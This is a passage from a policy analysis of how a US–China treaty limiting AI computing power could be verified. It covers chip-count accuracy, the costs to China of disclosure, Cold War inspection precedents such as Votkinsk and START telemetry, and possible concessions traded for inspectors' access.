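To equalise the gains in this example, negotiators could limit American inspectors so that Washington also gained only one bit. Its estimate would then be accurate to about ±17%, and Beijing's to ±5%. Or they could give Beijing better access until it too gained 2.75 bits. Beijing would then know the Western stock to about ±1.5%, or 300,000 H100e either way.

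Limiting what the Americans learn would make a poor arms-control agreement. With an uncertainty of ±17%, the top of Washington's estimated range would be 1.4 times the bottom, and a large hidden stock could fit inside it. Neither government would be safer just because both had learned equally little. Checking compliance depends on how much each side knows at the end, so a larger American gain doesn't by itself show that the inspections are unfair. The difference may still matter to Beijing for other reasons, since a country that reveals more may also expose more to harm.

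### How accurate a count has to be

How accurately each side needs to count chips depends on how the agreement uses the count. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, beneficial uses of AI, so most chips would keep running under supervision. A cruder deal would require each country to destroy an agreed share of its chips once AI reached some level of capability.

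Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed by watching a machine crush it, but they would find it much harder to establish what a working chip is computing. Destruction is wasteful, though, because the chips could have done safety research or ordinary commercial work. The closest precedents are nuclear arms-reduction treaties such as New START, although surplus warheads have almost no civilian use, while even old AI chips have many civilian uses.

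A deal like this requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has. Optimistically, intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5%, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. Companies have had little reason so far to disguise ordinary purchases, so their normal records should exist. A government that wanted the deal could also help by proving its own chip count during the negotiations.

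There are good reasons to doubt that 5% is so easy. Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and government agencies may not do much better than independent analysts in the next few years. Each side could reasonably distrust records written by the other side's companies. If the talks took place in a crisis, nobody would have much time to check those records.

The point about normal records is much stronger for the West than for China, because Huawei has reportedly bought dies and equipment through front companies, and smugglers have strong reasons to keep misleading records. So some of the concealment that optimists expect to come late has already happened, though to evade export controls rather than to cheat on a treaty.

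Even if both sides could reach ±5%, that might not be enough. Suppose inspectors miss a share *u* of a country's chips, and the country destroys a share *c* of the chips they know about. The known chips are 1 − *u* of the true stock, and a share 1 − *c* of them survives. All the missed chips survive too, so:

share left = (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*) + *u*

If a country agrees to cut its chips by 90% and inspectors miss 5% of them, it keeps 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.145, or 14.5%, of its chips instead of 10%. That is 45% more than it agreed to keep.

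The formula simplifies to (1 − *c*) + *cu*. The first term is what the agreement allows, and the second is the excess. A deeper cut shrinks the allowance and increases the excess, so the same counting error becomes much more serious.

| Agreed cut | Share the country may keep | Share it keeps if inspectors miss 5% | Excess over the allowance | Largest miss that keeps the excess to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
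| 25% | 75% | 76.25% | 1.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% | 0.1% |

The optimistic view is therefore reasonable for a deal that halves each country's chip stock, but wrong for one that destroys nearly all of it. If both countries kept half their chips, missing 5% of them would be a small violation. After a 99% cut, the missed chips would make up most of what remained.

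The table treats the miss as a fixed number, but real inspectors would estimate a range. Honest mistakes would usually fall within that range, but a government that knew the inspectors' margin of error could plan to hide as much as the margin allowed. Even with a well-calibrated 90% interval, the true stock would have a one-in-twenty chance of being above the top of the interval.

Overcounting could force China to destroy more chips than it agreed to. If the United States overestimates China's stock by 5% and demands the destruction of 90% of the estimated number, it is demanding 94.5% of the chips China actually has. China would keep 5.5% of its stock instead of the 10% the agreement promised. It would have to either accept the loss or prove that the extra chips had never existed, which could be very hard to do without opening more of its records.

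### Why Beijing may need the more accurate count

The same percentage error means very different amounts of computing power on the two sides. Five percent of the Western stock is 1 million H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of 904,000 for all the chips Chinese designers have supplied, though within its range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Five percent of the Chinese stock is only about 45,000 H100e. To notice 45,000 H100e missing from the Western stock, Beijing would have to know that stock to within about 0.2%.

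Under a 90% cut, the Western side could keep 2 million H100e and China about 90,000. If inspectors missed 5% of each side's stock, the Western side would have an extra 900,000 H100e, ten times China's entire allowance. China would have an extra 41,000, or about 2% of the Western allowance.

Whether Beijing therefore needs a more accurate count depends on what it fears. If it cares about the ratio between the two stocks, it needs only the same percentage accuracy as the Western side. The agreed ratio after the cut would be about 22 to 1 in the West's favour. If only the Western side hid 5%, the ratio would rise to 32 to 1, and if only China did, it would fall to 15 to 1. Either side's cheating would change the ratio by a factor of 1.45.

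If Beijing fears a secret training run, the absolute size of the hidden stock matters more. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be a thousand times the draft treaty's upper limit. If hidden chips work together at half their peak speed, a million H100e would finish it in under 12 days. The 45,000 that Washington might miss in China would need about eight and a half months, giving intelligence agencies and whistleblowers much more time to discover the project.

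Both margins are far too loose for smaller runs. The 45,000 H100e in China could reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours, and the million Western ones could reach it in 17 minutes. Inspectors could not enforce that limit on either side with a count accurate to ±5%. They would still need to watch declared data centres and search for hidden ones, using the count to check for large omissions.

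Beijing might reasonably worry about only part of the 20 million, because the Western stock belongs to many companies and is spread over many countries. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share of 20 million is about 14.4 million H100e, and 5% of it is 720,000, which is below ChinaTalk's central estimate for China. A secret American project would also have to take chips from companies that were using or renting them. On the other hand, Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a hidden million would equal more than a quarter of their combined total.

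The imbalance will probably grow. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom reached about 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-designed chips. A 5% error in counting Nvidia's 2026 output would exceed Huawei's entire output, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

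If the Western stock reaches 45 million H100e by the end of 2026, a 5% miss will be 2.25 million H100e. To keep the possible miss at 1 million, Beijing would have to know the stock to within about 2.2%. Company filings have not been that accurate even for Nvidia, so Beijing would probably need the chip counts in the companies' internal records as well as access to the plants.

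## Why the more secretive side gives up more

Equal inspections would probably harm China more than the United States, because they would reveal more Chinese figures that a rival doesn't already have and could use. Exact figures for Huawei and SMIC, for example, would help Washington decide where to aim its export controls. Missile treaties with Moscow had the same imbalance, though Moscow sometimes accepted it.

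### How proof of compliance can expose a country

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals often continue arms races, even when agreed limits would save both of them money, because inspections could help the inspecting side attack or pressure the other. Fear of cheating also plays a part, but a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors see enough to prove that it was keeping its word. States often refuse because the same access could make them less secure, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff.

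In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches for it. The first state keeps to a deal only if its rival is likely enough to catch it cheating. If we ignore the model's discount on future payoffs, the lowest chance of detection that makes a deal work is:

minimum chance of detection = ((*λG* − *k*) ÷ *S* − *λ*) ÷ (1 − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *G* is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than under punishment, and *S* is the two sides' total benefit from the deal. With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *G* = 60 and *S* = 10, inspectors need at least a 44% chance of catching each attempt. If the weapons are worth half as much to the cheater, 11% is enough.

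The model also sets an upper limit on access. Above some level, inspectors learn so much about the host's weaknesses that their government would do better to exploit those weaknesses than to keep the deal. If that limit were the level of access that gives a 30% chance of detection, no amount of access in the first example would satisfy both governments. But if inspections revealed only whether the host was arming, a deal would always be possible, because the host could allow more access until cheating stopped being worthwhile.

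Coe and Vaynman's definition of exploitation includes invasion, limited strikes, support for a coup, a faster arms build-up and sanctions, so American export controls on chips would count.

A state that controls its press and has its military run the inspected sites probably gives up more by accepting inspections, because inspectors would come across many other secrets there. In a country with a free press and civilian plants, much of what they saw would already be public. China is closer to the first description, though companies run its chip plants. SMIC's advanced lines also make Huawei's phone processors, so inspectors counting AI chips would learn about another important business.

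Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. United Nations inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because he could have hidden weapons work there, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect his regime rather than to hide weapons.

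They find similar fears in talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Their documents are good evidence that officials worried about what inspectors would see. It is harder to show that this worry alone prevented agreements, because negotiators often had other reasons to refuse.

### Why public figures cost little to inspect

A state that has already lost a secret has less reason to keep inspectors away from it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the extreme case. If intelligence agencies and other outside monitoring have already revealed everything that inspectors might see by accident, the state no longer has to trade secrecy for inspection, because "there is nothing more to reveal".

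Inspections would reveal little new about Nvidia's total output or TSMC's packaging capacity, because outsiders can already estimate both. Beijing has its own export controls, for example on rare earths, but it doesn't need inspectors to learn which step in the Western supply chain is under the most strain.

The corollary applies less well to commercial secrets, which open societies also have, such as Google's and Amazon's chip numbers or TSMC's yields and customer orders. Harack and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology companies, potentially including their trade secrets.

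Even when a production figure is harmless to disclose, the visit needed to confirm it can reveal sensitive information. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Chinese inspectors at TSMC could see which buildings hold the machines that would be hardest to replace and where the backup power is, and they might pick up manufacturing know-how. Taiwan could reasonably refuse such visits even if Nvidia published its exact output every month. For the US side, sharing company records would be much less risky than opening plants.

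The number of chips is itself sensitive for China. Harack and colleagues say that a check may avoid the tradeoff between proving compliance and protecting secrets if it proves compliance and reveals nothing else. That works when the secret is separate from the evidence, such as a new missile in a factory that used to make banned ones. It is harder when the secret is the number of chips and that same number is the evidence of compliance.

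An inspectorate could reveal less by reporting only whether China was below an agreed cap. If the cap were a million H100-equivalents (H100e), Washington could not tell from a "yes" whether the true figure was 200,000 or 900,000. But each government would have to trust the inspectorate to report violations and keep everything else confidential. Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival can infiltrate such a body, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. If Washington wanted to do its own check of production against the chips at declared sites, it would also need the actual numbers.

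### What Washington could do with exact Chinese figures

With exact figures, Washington could tell which shortage limits Chinese output. Suppose Chinese fabs could supply enough logic dies for a million AI chips a year, but memory makers could supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 600,000. Ignoring packaging losses, output would be 600,000 chips. A new export control that cut the memory supply by a fifth would reduce output by 120,000 chips. One that cut the die supply by a fifth would not reduce output, because there would still be enough dies for 800,000 chips.

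If Washington could impose only one of these controls and had no idea which would work, it would reduce China's output by 60,000 chips on average. With exact figures from inspections, it would choose the memory control and reduce output by 120,000. In this example, inspections would double the expected damage to China without making the controls any stronger.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the United States already restricts both high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. But it can't enforce every rule equally well, and each new rule reduces foreign suppliers' sales and allied governments' goodwill. A year of wafer and memory records would probably show Washington whether memory or manufacturing capacity is the bottleneck, and therefore which rules to concentrate on.

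Inspectors could also learn when a shortage would start. Suppose packaging records showed that Huawei had 2.5 million foreign memory stacks left and was using eight in each of 60,000 chips a month. At 480,000 stacks a month, the supply would last a little over five months. American trade negotiators could then stall until the shortage began and Beijing needed a deal more urgently.

Records of machines and parts would expose suppliers as well. If inspectors recorded a machine's serial number to check for undeclared plants, the toolmaker could use it to identify the shell company that bought the machine for Huawei, and Washington could then sanction that company. A treaty could forbid this use of the data, but Beijing would struggle to prove that a sanction was based on inspection records rather than ordinary intelligence work.

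The harm to China would also depend on whether its output was lower or higher than Washington believed. Either is possible, since forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 155,000 H100e to more than a million.

If inspectors found only 200,000 H100e, Washington would probably conclude that its controls were working and see little reason to relax them. Chinese negotiators could no longer claim convincingly that China was close to replacing American chips. A similar Soviet bluff failed in 1961. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted about his long-range missiles, but American satellites found very few. That October, a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Some historians think the exposure helped push Khrushchev into placing missiles in Cuba the next year, so exposing a rival's weakness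 can be dangerous for the stronger side too.

A figure of more than a million H100e would have less predictable effects. American officials might decide that the controls were leaking and tighten them, or decide that the controls had failed and let Nvidia sell to China. The finding would hardly change the assessment of who was ahead, because Western companies would probably still sell more than 20 times as much computing power that year.

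China's silence about its chip output is weak evidence of how many chips it makes, because it has reasons to stay quiet whether output is high or low. Announcing high output could bring tighter controls, and without inspections the announcement might not convince anyone. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state would publish any fact that gave it an advantage, whether or not a treaty required it to. Under that assumption, China would announce high output if it had it, so its silence would be a sign of weakness.

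### Whether secrecy protects the weaker side

Britain's admirals defended secrecy in 1932 because their country was weaker than it looked. They told the cabinet that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. British officials also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". According to Coe and Vaynman, British resistance to inspections caused several attempts at general disarmament to fail.

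Chinese specialists on nuclear weapons have long made a similar case for China. Li Bin has argued that a small nuclear force is safer if other countries don't know its exact size. Wu Riqiang has argued that China could deter an attack as long as the attacker couldn't be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. Suppose an attacker has located 100 missiles. If it knows that China has exactly 100, it may believe that it can destroy them all. If it thinks China might have 150, it has to expect retaliation.

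Chinese diplomats also argue that a country's intentions, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, matter more than how many weapons it has, and that it is unfair for countries with much larger arsenals to expect the same openness from everyone. The US side has perhaps 20 times as much AI computing power as Chinese designers have supplied, so a Chinese negotiator could similarly argue that the US can open up first and lose little.

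Only part of the nuclear argument applies to chips. Uncertainty about missiles protects China because even a few missiles that survived an attack could destroy cities, but a few thousand hidden AI chips would not deter anyone in the same way. Secrecy about chips gives China a smaller benefit, mainly by making export controls less accurate and China's bargaining position harder to judge.

Critics of secrecy reply that rivals will assume the worst. In 2011, a Georgetown University project led by former Pentagon official Phillip Karber suggested that China might be hiding as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads in tunnels, when most specialists thought it had a few hundred. Iraq suffered far more from such suspicion. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in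 2003.

American officials have not publicly assumed the highest plausible figure for Chinese chip output. The Commerce Department's low estimate of the most chips Huawei would make in 2025 supported its claim that export controls were working. Without reliable figures, officials can choose the estimate that suits their argument, which may be a low one.

Secrecy would hurt China more under an agreement than it does now. Today, uncertainty about how many chips China has mainly makes American controls less precise. Under a cap, American officials would have to consider how many chips China might be hiding, so they would focus on the high end of their estimates. An overestimate could lead to China losing chips it was entitled to keep, so Beijing would want to prove its true number. But it would have to reveal that number before it knew whether the agreement would last.

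### The Open Skies offer of 1955

As early as 1951, CIA analysts compared the "collateral" information that American and Soviet inspectors would pick up, in an estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote. They expected the United States to learn relatively more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. They also expected the Soviet Union to learn a lot about atomic research, where its own intelligence was weak. The CIA wanted to limit inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw no other way to be sure that Moscow was complying.

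President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an equal exchange with the Soviet Union at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. Each country would give the other complete plans of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from its newspapers, maps and public hearings. American officials knew far less about where Soviet bases and factories were, so they would have learned more from the same flights.

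Moscow rejected the offer as a cover for spying, and no agreement followed. The Soviet objection was self-interested but largely correct, since photographs that could reveal preparations for an attack could also help American planners choose targets.

Refusing kept the Soviet Union hidden only briefly. American U-2 spy planes began flying over it in 1956, and satellites started returning photographs in 1960. By the early 1970s satellites were good enough for the two countries to limit their missiles without inspectors, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A treaty on observation flights followed in 1992. By then satellites had photographed much of what the aircraft would see, so Moscow gave up less secrecy by allowing the flights than it would have in 1955.

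### Votkinsk and Utah under the missile treaty

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the closest precedent for inspecting chip plants, because it let each side station inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The officials settled for much narrower inspection rights.

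Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections. The inspectors could watch the gates day and night and walk along the fence, but they could not enter the plant. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

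The two plants were very different. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a modern missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railcars, so the Americans needed to check that an SS-25 canister didn't hold an SS-20. They could weigh and measure the railcars, use an imaging system to find the length and diameter of the missile inside, and have a canister opened eight times a year.

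The plant at Magna had made motors for the American Pershing II missile, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that this work stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. Negotiators included the plant "for reasons of reciprocity". Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. At first the Soviet inspectors had only a tape measure and a measuring rod to check whether large cargo was larger than a Pershing II stage.

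The two sides had nearly identical main inspection rights, but the Americans learned more. They could count the newest Soviet missiles, which the treaty did not limit, as they left the factory. At Magna, the Soviets confirmed that a plant which had stopped making missile motors was not sending any out. Magna still mattered politically because it was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. The American general in charge promised that escorts would make sure the inspectors did "what they have to, but no more".

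Moscow accepted the imbalance for several reasons. It wanted to keep making a missile that looked like a banned one, so it had to let the Americans tell the two apart. The inspectors stayed outside the plant, where they could not see how it worked. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. The treaty also required the United States to destroy its own missiles of this type, which had worried Moscow. The Soviet Union still had to destroy far more missiles than the United States, 1,752 against 689, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

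The most serious dispute was over the imaging system. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the American plan for storing the system's data on tape. On 1 March a missile left the plant, and the two sides agreed to hold its railcar in a building under American observation while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March the Soviets took the railcar away and sent out two more missiles without imaging. The American Secretary of State protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on new procedures, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the system was working by the end of the month.

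The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 because START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave them a new right to be there. During talks on its replacement, New START, American officials wanted to keep the post. They were worried about Russia's mobile missiles, and Russia about how many extra warheads American submarines could carry. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011), a specialist blog, describes access to Votkinsk as Russia's "red line" and says it had become a heated political issue there.

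Vladimir Belous, a retired Russian general, said that inspections at the Votkinsk plant "would benefit only the United States", in a translation by Watching America. Kyl (2009), a Republican senator who criticised the negotiations, asked how the United States would monitor Russia's new RS-24 missile without those inspections. Though on opposite sides, both men believed the inspections were much more valuable to Washington than to Moscow. Russia won the argument, and New START did not provide for permanent inspectors at the plant.

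### The dispute over missile-test data

During a test flight, a missile radios back performance data, known as telemetry. START required each side to share this data after every test and provide the information needed to interpret it. The treaty also prohibited both sides from jamming or encrypting the signals.

The rule became unequal when only one country was developing new missiles. The Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue* explained that Russia was testing new designs, while the United States was rebuilding existing missiles such as the Trident. American analysts therefore received data on missiles they hadn't seen before, while Russian analysts received little new data. By early 2010, the Russians saw the rule as "burdensome and unequal", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear*.

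Russia's second objection was that permanent plant monitoring and unlimited test data had no value because neither helped to verify a specific limit in the new treaty, according to PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021). The treaty limited how many weapons each side deployed, and data on a missile's performance would not reveal that number. Some American supporters of the treaty agreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that American intelligence agencies would probably like to keep both measures but might not need them to check compliance.

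A government may want to know more about a chip plant than the agreement requires it to know. If an agreement capped total computing power, inspectors would need to know the number of finished chips and their speed. They would not need to know SMIC's yield unless they suspected that the plant was reporting good dies as scrap.

Belous only partly supported the Russian position. He opposed the inspections at Votkinsk but thought that exchanging test data promoted "greater transparency and trust". A country may find it easier to publish data about itself than to accept foreign inspectors at its factory gate, even when the other side gains more from both.

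Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that the governments compromised by exchanging data on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. Each country chose which of its own launches to include. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that the two sides had agreed to share data on just one launch each for 2011, and predicted that Russia would choose old missiles over new ones. The compromise made the exchange more equal mainly by reducing what the United States learned.

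Chip negotiators could repeat this mistake by agreeing that each side would open five plants of its own choice. China could choose factories that have little to do with AI, and the United States could choose plants where inspectors would learn as little as they did at Magna. Both countries would then comply with the agreement without learning much about each other's output.

The rest of New START still gave both countries 18 inspections a year and regular data on each other's forces. This exchange continued despite the argument over who learned more, until it broke down over the war in Ukraine, which had little to do with inspections. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, including test data, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.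 The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

The missile cases probably understate what China would risk. Knowing how many SS-25s left Votkinsk did not help Washington stop the plant from making them, because the Soviet Union did not depend on American suppliers for its missiles. Chinese chip plants depend on foreign machines and, at least until recently, on foreign memory. The United States and its allies control many of those supplies, so they could use a production record to design and impose a new restriction within months.

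Monitoring only the gate would also protect less information at a chip plant. Inspectors outside a Chinese packaging plant could count and test finished chips without learning how many wafers SMIC had started or how many dies had failed. But if about 560,000 Ascend chips came out in a year, analysts would notice that the total matched earlier estimates of the memory supply and suspect that memory was the bottleneck. Gate monitoring would also miss a secret packaging line. To find one, inspectors would have to track dies and memory from the plants that made them, and the tracking records would show which part was scarce.

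Satellites are unlikely to save a chip agreement as they saved missile talks after Open Skies, because they can photograph missile silos but can't distinguish AI wafers from phone wafers. Washington would still need China's cooperation to learn the product mix, unless spies or intercepted messages revealed it.

Inspections may be easier to accept for chips than for missiles in one respect. Missile plants work in secret even in open countries, while chip companies routinely share some production information with investors and customers. Cambricon already publishes how many chips it makes. If Huawei did the same for several years, an inspection that confirmed its number would reveal less, just as it would for Nvidia. The first disclosure would still harm China.

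China could not take that information back if the agreement collapsed. Russia stopped providing new data in 2023, but American analysts still had what they had learned at Votkinsk. Some chip data would lose its value quickly. SMIC's wafer starts in 2026 would be a poor guide to its output in 2029 if it kept expanding. But Washington could immediately use the name of a front company, and Huawei would have to find another way to buy its machines.

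## Trading extra Chinese access for other concessions

Because inspections would harm China more than the United States, Washington may have to offer other concessions for extra access to Chinese plants. China would have to gain more from those concessions than it loses by granting the access, and the United States would have to value the access more than what it concedes. Diplomats call this "issue linkage", which means settling two separate disputes in one deal so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other.

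The most promising U.S. concessions would make disclosure less harmful to China or help China without raising its chip output. Examples are a halt to new export controls, tariff cuts and rented computing power. The United States has relaxed a chip control before, but it asked for money rather than inspections, and China kept most of the chips out.

### When a deal is possible

Chinese production figures would help both governments check an agreement, and each side gains from an agreement it can check. The figures would also help Washington compete with China, mainly by showing it where to aim export controls, and that would leave China worse off.

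This gives each government a limit:

least China would accept = China's loss in the rivalry − the agreement's value to China

most the US would pay = US gain in the rivalry + the agreement's value to the US

A deal is possible only if the second number is larger than the first. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that a payment is worth as much to China as it costs the United States.

| Case | Agreement's value to each side | US gain in the rivalry | China's loss in the rivalry | Least China would accept | Most the US would pay | Deal? |
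|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable agreement | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Weak agreement | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | No |
| Weak agreement, most uses of the data banned | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| No agreement | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |

China loses more than the United States gains in the first three rows because American and allied companies also lose some sales under a well-aimed export control. In the last row the gain and loss are equal, so a payment of 4 would leave both governments no better off and neither would have a reason to trade. Washington could therefore buy intelligence from Beijing only if the deal included a shared benefit or a payment that the two sides value differently.

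A concession of that kind could make the weak agreement worthwhile for both sides. If the United States loses 4 from the concession and China gains 8, the United States comes out ahead by 5 − 4 = 1, and China by 8 − 7 = 1. AI chips are a poor choice of concession, because much of what China would gain from them is what American officials fear.

In a real negotiation, neither government would know how much the other stood to gain or lose from access. Beijing could exaggerate how much access would harm it. If China offered to open SMIC's fabs in return for a small concession, it might have little to hide, or it might have moved the important production to an undeclared site. Washington would also have to agree on its concessions before it knew what its inspectors would find.

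### How linkage worked in alliance talks

The best statistical evidence on issue linkage comes from military alliances. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, studied European alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945 to see whether offers of trade cooperation helped produce agreements. Earlier datasets mostly covered signed treaties, so researchers couldn't use them to test whether an offer made signing more likely. Poast therefore searched diplomatic histories for failed talks. Of the 308 negotiations he found, 127 ended without an alliance.

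He then compared talks that included a trade offer with similar talks that did not, adjusting for factors such as army size and the number of states involved. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that from 1860 onwards, trade offers made agreement 36 percentage points more likely. Historians may have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed, and allowing for that lowers the largest plausible effect to 23 points.

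Trade provisions also seemed to make alliances last. The evidence comes from buffer states, which are risky allies because they lie between two hostile rivals. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often.

Before 1860, trade offers did not help. The estimate for those years is a 51-point fall in the chance of agreement, though it comes from a very small sample. A likely reason is that European governments did not yet value free-trade deals much.

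The evidence is weak for chip inspections. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer. States may also have offered trade mainly when they already expected an agreement, and the comparison corrects for this only as far as historical records allow. Alliance partners usually share an enemy, while chip inspections would have to work between rivals. The contrast before and after 1860 is probably the most useful finding for chip negotiators, because it suggests that a concession helps only if the other government wants it.

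Harack and colleagues cite this research to argue that AI negotiations have a good chance of success because governments can bargain over many things at once. Adding issues makes it more likely that some combination will suit both sides. But every added issue also brings in people who will oppose the deal because of that issue.

### What Washington has been willing to sell

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to FDD, a Washington research institute that opposed the decision, the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China (*Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).

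The rule that followed in January capped China's purchases of each type of chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated that this would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice the output CNAS expected from Chinese fabs that year. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so these purchases would provide nearly as much computing power as all the chips Chinese designers had ever supplied, on ChinaTalk's central estimate.

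Washington asked for little information in return. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) include checks on buyers, tests of the chips in the United States and protection for American customers' supply, but Washington would learn nothing about China's own production from any of them.

Beijing did not want most of the chips. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the shipments in mid-September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Another 600,000 or so were reportedly in storage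 in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At roughly $28,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $17 billion, seven times the quarter's licensed sales to China. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The arrangement never included the more advanced Blackwell chips. Nvidia had asked to sell them, but the Trump administration did not give permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

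The official American position had hardened by September 2026. On September 25, during Xi's visit to Washington, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the United States had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) contrasts this with the May 2024 AI safety talks in Geneva, where Chinese negotiators tied progress to the removal of the controls, according to former Biden administration officials. The Geneva demand is the clearest known case of China proposing such a link, which Greer's statement appears to reject.

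Greer's wording left some room to bargain over chip controls, because Washington decides which controls count as national security issues. It had restricted chips like the H200 on security grounds for years before Trump agreed to allow their sale. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by The Korea Times, said neither government would acknowledge progress on chip controls because any concession would be unpopular at home. The lack of any mention of progress in the official statements is therefore weak evidence that nobody is bargaining.

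China also seemed less interested in making concessions for relief from export controls than it had been in 2024. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34% to 21%. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing has become more confident in its own chip industry, which would explain why it turned away H200 chips that its companies could have used.

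Washington added controls in November instead of relaxing more of them. One new rule bars renting large amounts of AI computing power to Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". Beijing may now care more about preventing new controls than removing old ones.

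### What Washington could offer

Article VI of the draft treaty puts the same duties on both countries and names no concession in return for access to Chinese plants. The concessions below are therefore options rather than existing offers, although parts of them have come up in real negotiations or research. Most of the objectors in the table are inferred from each group's interests.

| Payment | Can Washington withdraw it? | Does it change Chinese chip output? | Likely objectors in Washington | Likely objectors in Beijing |
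|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to new export controls | Yes, at any time | It protects planned growth | Congress | Officials who think China has already paid for this |
| Sales of finished chips | Future sales only | No, but it adds to China's stock | Congress | Supporters of self-reliance |
| Chipmaking machines and memory | Future deliveries only | Yes, greatly | Congress, security officials | Chinese makers of the same products |
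| Openness about US chips | No | No | Google, Amazon, the military | Officials who distrust American records |
| Higher production quota | Until China has made the chips | Yes, if China has spare capacity | Officials who want to keep the US lead | Opponents of any cap |
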